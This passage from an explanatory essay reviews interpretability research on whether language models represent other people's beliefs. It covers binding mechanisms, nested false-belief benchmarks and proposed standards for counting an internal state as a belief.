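Llama might answer "What did Carla put in the cup?" in much the same way as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" A sceptic can therefore argue that Prakash and colleagues found a general system for linking people with things.

There is good evidence that models have such a system. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", which don't require tracking anyone's beliefs. Models again retrieved items by their place in the order, but this became unreliable in the middle of longer lists. In the middle of 20-pair lists, it accounted for only about 20% of the models' behaviour, and they relied more on other ways of linking the words. Models may therefore use more than ordering labels to handle stories longer than Bob and Carla's.

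Models also seem to use a general mechanism to separate belief from reality. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, found that models use much the same part of their activations to distinguish reality from a belief, a painting, the past or a hypothetical. An intervention trained on one of these gave substantial control over the others. However, the models tested had about 3 billion parameters, and the same researchers found that models of that size could not reliably infer beliefs from what a character saw.

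A system can use general parts and still have ToM, since people presumably also use general memory to remember what Sally saw. The step from what someone perceives to what they believe is the most specific to ToM and matters most to the dispute, but researchers understand it least. Steele and colleagues' models depend on that step. When the researchers changed which of two painters a character had watched, the model changed its answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. But they did this by rewriting the text and have not located the computation inside the model. Prakash and colleagues are likewise unsure what their visibility lookback retrieves.

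Searching for parameters that affect ToM scores has the same problem. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed no more than 5 in every 100,000 parameters, chosen for their effect on false-belief tasks. Llama-3-8B's average score on Kosinski's kinds of story fell from 62% to 49%, while changing random parameters had no such effect. But the chosen changes also made models worse at repeating a text and answering general-knowledge questions. Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way these models encode the position of words. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, which encodes position differently. A model that encodes word order badly will do badly on false-belief stories, so the lower scores don't show that the changed parameters store social understanding.

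### Harder and less tidy stories

Work on more varied material suggests that models' representations of other people's beliefs are fragile. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes research that extended Zhu and colleagues' probes to more models. The representations were more reliable in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. But prompt changes that should have made no difference disturbed the representation of a character's belief, while the representation of the facts stayed fairly stable. The errors models make when stories are altered may therefore begin before they produce an answer.

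*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause of errors about layered beliefs. It first notes that many questions are easier than they look. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch each other watching a cake being moved, the answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" depends on that one event. Only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions in Hi-ToM depended on a different event for each layer.

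The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that have a different event for each layer of belief. Four leading models, answering directly, averaged 73.5% on one-layer questions and 20.0% on four-layer questions. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Interventions on two open-weight models linked many of the errors to retrieving evidence for a shallower belief, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is. People who could not reread the stories got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, so these failures are weak evidence that a model lacks ToM.

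You and colleagues then had the models convert each story into a record of who saw what and who knew about it, and used an ordinary program to look up the answers. Average accuracy on the written stories rose from about 55% with step-by-step reasoning to 76.6%. Much of the difficulty was therefore in searching the record, which a program can do without any concept of belief.

### What would answer the sceptic

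Whether any of these representations counts as a belief depends on the standard we use. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote these for a model's own beliefs, but we can adapt them to the beliefs it attributes to Bob. The representation should match what Bob could know, fit with the other beliefs the model attributes to him, take the same form across different subjects, and affect the model's answers. Prakash and colleagues have strong evidence of use but weaker evidence of uniformity, because the model stored the labels differently in BigToM's stories. A representation can also meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, so two researchers could accept the same measurements and disagree about whether they had found a belief.

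A more demanding experiment would give Bob a false belief and test whether one internal state stands for it. Suppose Carla secretly replaces the beer in his bottle with water. The model should reach the same state whether Bob missed the swap, believed a misleading label or trusted a colleague who lied to him. Changing that state from "beer" to "water" should change the model's predictions about what Bob will tell a customer, whether he will serve the bottle and whether the taste will surprise him. It should not change the model's answer about what is in the bottle. Such a state would fit Whiten's description of mind-reading.

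The same state should also explain the model's failures. In the story about the transparent bag of popcorn, researchers could check whether the model fails to represent Sam as knowing about the popcorn, or represents that knowledge but answers from the label anyway. If they could use the activations to predict which new altered stories a model would get wrong, that would be strong evidence that they had found more than a pattern that fits the standard stories.

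None of the experiments described here does all of this. Zhu and colleagues came closest to connecting belief with action, but the effect was small. Steele and colleagues asked only for the name of a colour or material. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude, so companies would have to run the experiment themselves or give others access.

Success would answer sceptics who think models pass by using shortcuts, but not those who want the model to use, in Hu and colleagues' terms, the same computation as people, since psychologists still disagree about what that computation is.
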